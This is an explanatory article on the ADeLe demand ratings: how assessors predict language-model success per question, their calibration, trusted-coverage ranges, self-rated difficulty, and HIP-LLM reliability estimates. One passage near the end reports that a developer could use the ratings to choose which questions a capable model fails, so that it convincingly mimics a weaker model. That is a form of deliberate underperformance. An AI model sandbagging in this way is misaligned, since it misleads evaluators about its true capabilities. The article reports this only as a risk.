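A user with a particular question needs a prediction that accounts for all the question's demands. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor, a random forest that uses the question's 18 ratings and an estimate of how easily someone could guess the answer to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly.

They measured the assessor's accuracy by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for chest X-rays. Here it is the chance that the assessor ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. They compared the assessor with a random forest that used average word features of the question, and with a Llama model they had trained to predict success from the full text of the questions.

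| Test | ADeLe's ratings | Word features | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The last two rows show results on whole tasks and whole benchmarks that were held out for testing. The *Nature* version gives 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for ADeLe, so the results hardly changed between versions.

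On familiar tasks, the 18 ratings rank questions no better than the trained Llama model does, though the assessor trains in seconds on a laptop and the Llama model took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings do have an advantage on new material. For GPT-4o on new benchmarks, the word features scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing. The test itself may explain part of this low score, because removing a hard benchmark leaves easier questions in the training data, so an assessor with no useful information will predict too much success on the benchmark it hasn't seen.

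ADeLe's own drop on new benchmarks came mostly from the models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. For GPT-4o the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83, but for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to having too few benchmarks, which leaves many combinations of demands untested, and too few questions hard enough that the best models fail them.

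Some of the predictive power also comes from features that have little to do with abilities. An assessor that used only atypicality, volume and guessability scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks.

### From a ranking to a trusted range

An assessor can rank questions well and still give the wrong probabilities, so a user with an error limit also needs good calibration. If the assessor gives each question in a large set a 90% chance of success, the model should get about 90% of them right. On familiar tasks, the average gap between predicted and actual success was about 1 percentage point for ADeLe and 4 points for the trained Llama model. On new benchmarks, the gaps were about 4 and 12 points.

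This lets users define a trusted range without using abilities. Someone who wants at most 10% error can accept only the questions for which the assessor predicts at least a 90% chance of success. The calibration counts in the *Nature* supplement show how much of the question set that would cover.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Questions with at least 90% predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84% | 55% |
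| GPT-4o | 71% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.6% |

These figures are for familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the average gap for GPT-4o was about 6 points, so a user would have to require a higher predicted success, which would reduce coverage.

Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting success from the abilities alone, without training an assessor. They subtracted each demand from the model's ability on that scale, turned each difference into a probability, and took a kind of average. In their example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is two levels too low. But the four probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67%, and the type of average that worked best in the tests gives 57%, so the formula predicts that the system will probably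 succeed. With 18 scales, one ability that is too low for the system to succeed can affect the average even less.

This formula reached an average AUROC of 0.76, but its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average. It can help explain why a model is likely to fail, but it is too rough to enforce a 10% limit.

### Newer models

The *Nature* version reports results for the same 15 models as the preprint. The newest date from around the turn of 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. The abilities and coverage figures above therefore describe older systems and should not be used to decide what a current model can do.

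The ratings don't depend on which models take the test, so a developer can reuse them. The team also offers a reduced set of 6,179 questions, which gave similar ability profiles at about a third of the cost. However, they chose benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's level scored below 75%, so a much stronger model may get most of these questions right at every level. Its curve would then be nearly flat, and its ability would depend mainly on the artificial point at level 20. The measured success rates would still be informative, but finding the upper limit of such a model's range would require harder questions.

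Developers could also manipulate results on a published set of questions. Zhou and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could use the ratings to choose which questions a capable model should fail, so that its profile convincingly resembles a weaker model's.

### Asking the model itself

A language model can also estimate how hard a question is, which would save the work of rating it on 18 scales. For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5 and gave it no further guidance. They then trained assessors on that single number.

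GPT-4o's single difficulty rating predicted its own success on familiar tasks with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the 18 scales. The single rating therefore helps predict where GPT-4o will fail, but it misses a good deal of what the detailed ratings capture. Averaged over all 15 models, its AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on new benchmarks.

The advantage of the 18 scales was smaller for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the single rating predicted the successes of the two largest DeepSeek models in the study at least as well as the 18 scales did, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.71 compared with 0.69 and 0.70. The single rating is therefore a sensible first choice for a developer testing a reasoning model on unfamiliar work, since it needs only one request per question.

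A model may rate a question as hard for people but easy for itself, so rating a question's difficulty is different from judging its own chance of answering correctly. Other researchers have asked models directly for their confidence. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 tasks in which a separate assessor predicted success better than the models' own confidence did. A company can build such an assessor without access to the model's internals, but it needs graded answers from that model.

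### From single questions to a day's work

*HIP-LLM* (2025) applies software reliability engineering to language models. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing, under a stated operational profile (the mix of tasks the model is expected to face).

HIP-LLM arranges tasks in a hierarchy, with subdomains inside domains, and estimates the failure rate at each level. The estimate for each subdomain draws on data from related subdomains, much as shrinkage does for small slices. A Bayesian estimate normally starts from one set of assumptions about likely failure rates, called a prior. HIP-LLM uses a range of priors and reports the range of estimates they produce, so a user can see how much the result depends on assumptions that the data can't settle.

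Suppose a small business gives a model 20 tasks a day, 15 in programming and 5 on tax. In tests, the model fails on 2% of programming tasks and 8% of tax questions. By the reweighting formula, its failure rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 8% = 3.5% per task. If failures are independent, the chance of a day without a failure is 0.965²⁰, or 49%. If the estimated failure rate ranges from 3% to 4% depending on the prior, that chance ranges from 54% to 44%.

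Domains are topic labels too, so the estimate can be wrong if the business's tasks are harder than the test's. Say the 2% for programming comes from a test where the model failed 0.5% of the easy tasks, which made up 80% of the test, and 8% of the hard tasks, which made up the other 20%. If half of the business's programming tasks are hard, the failure rate for programming rises to 4.25%, and the chance of a day without a failure drops from 49% to 34%. Splitting each domain by demand level would let the business correct for this before relying on the model.
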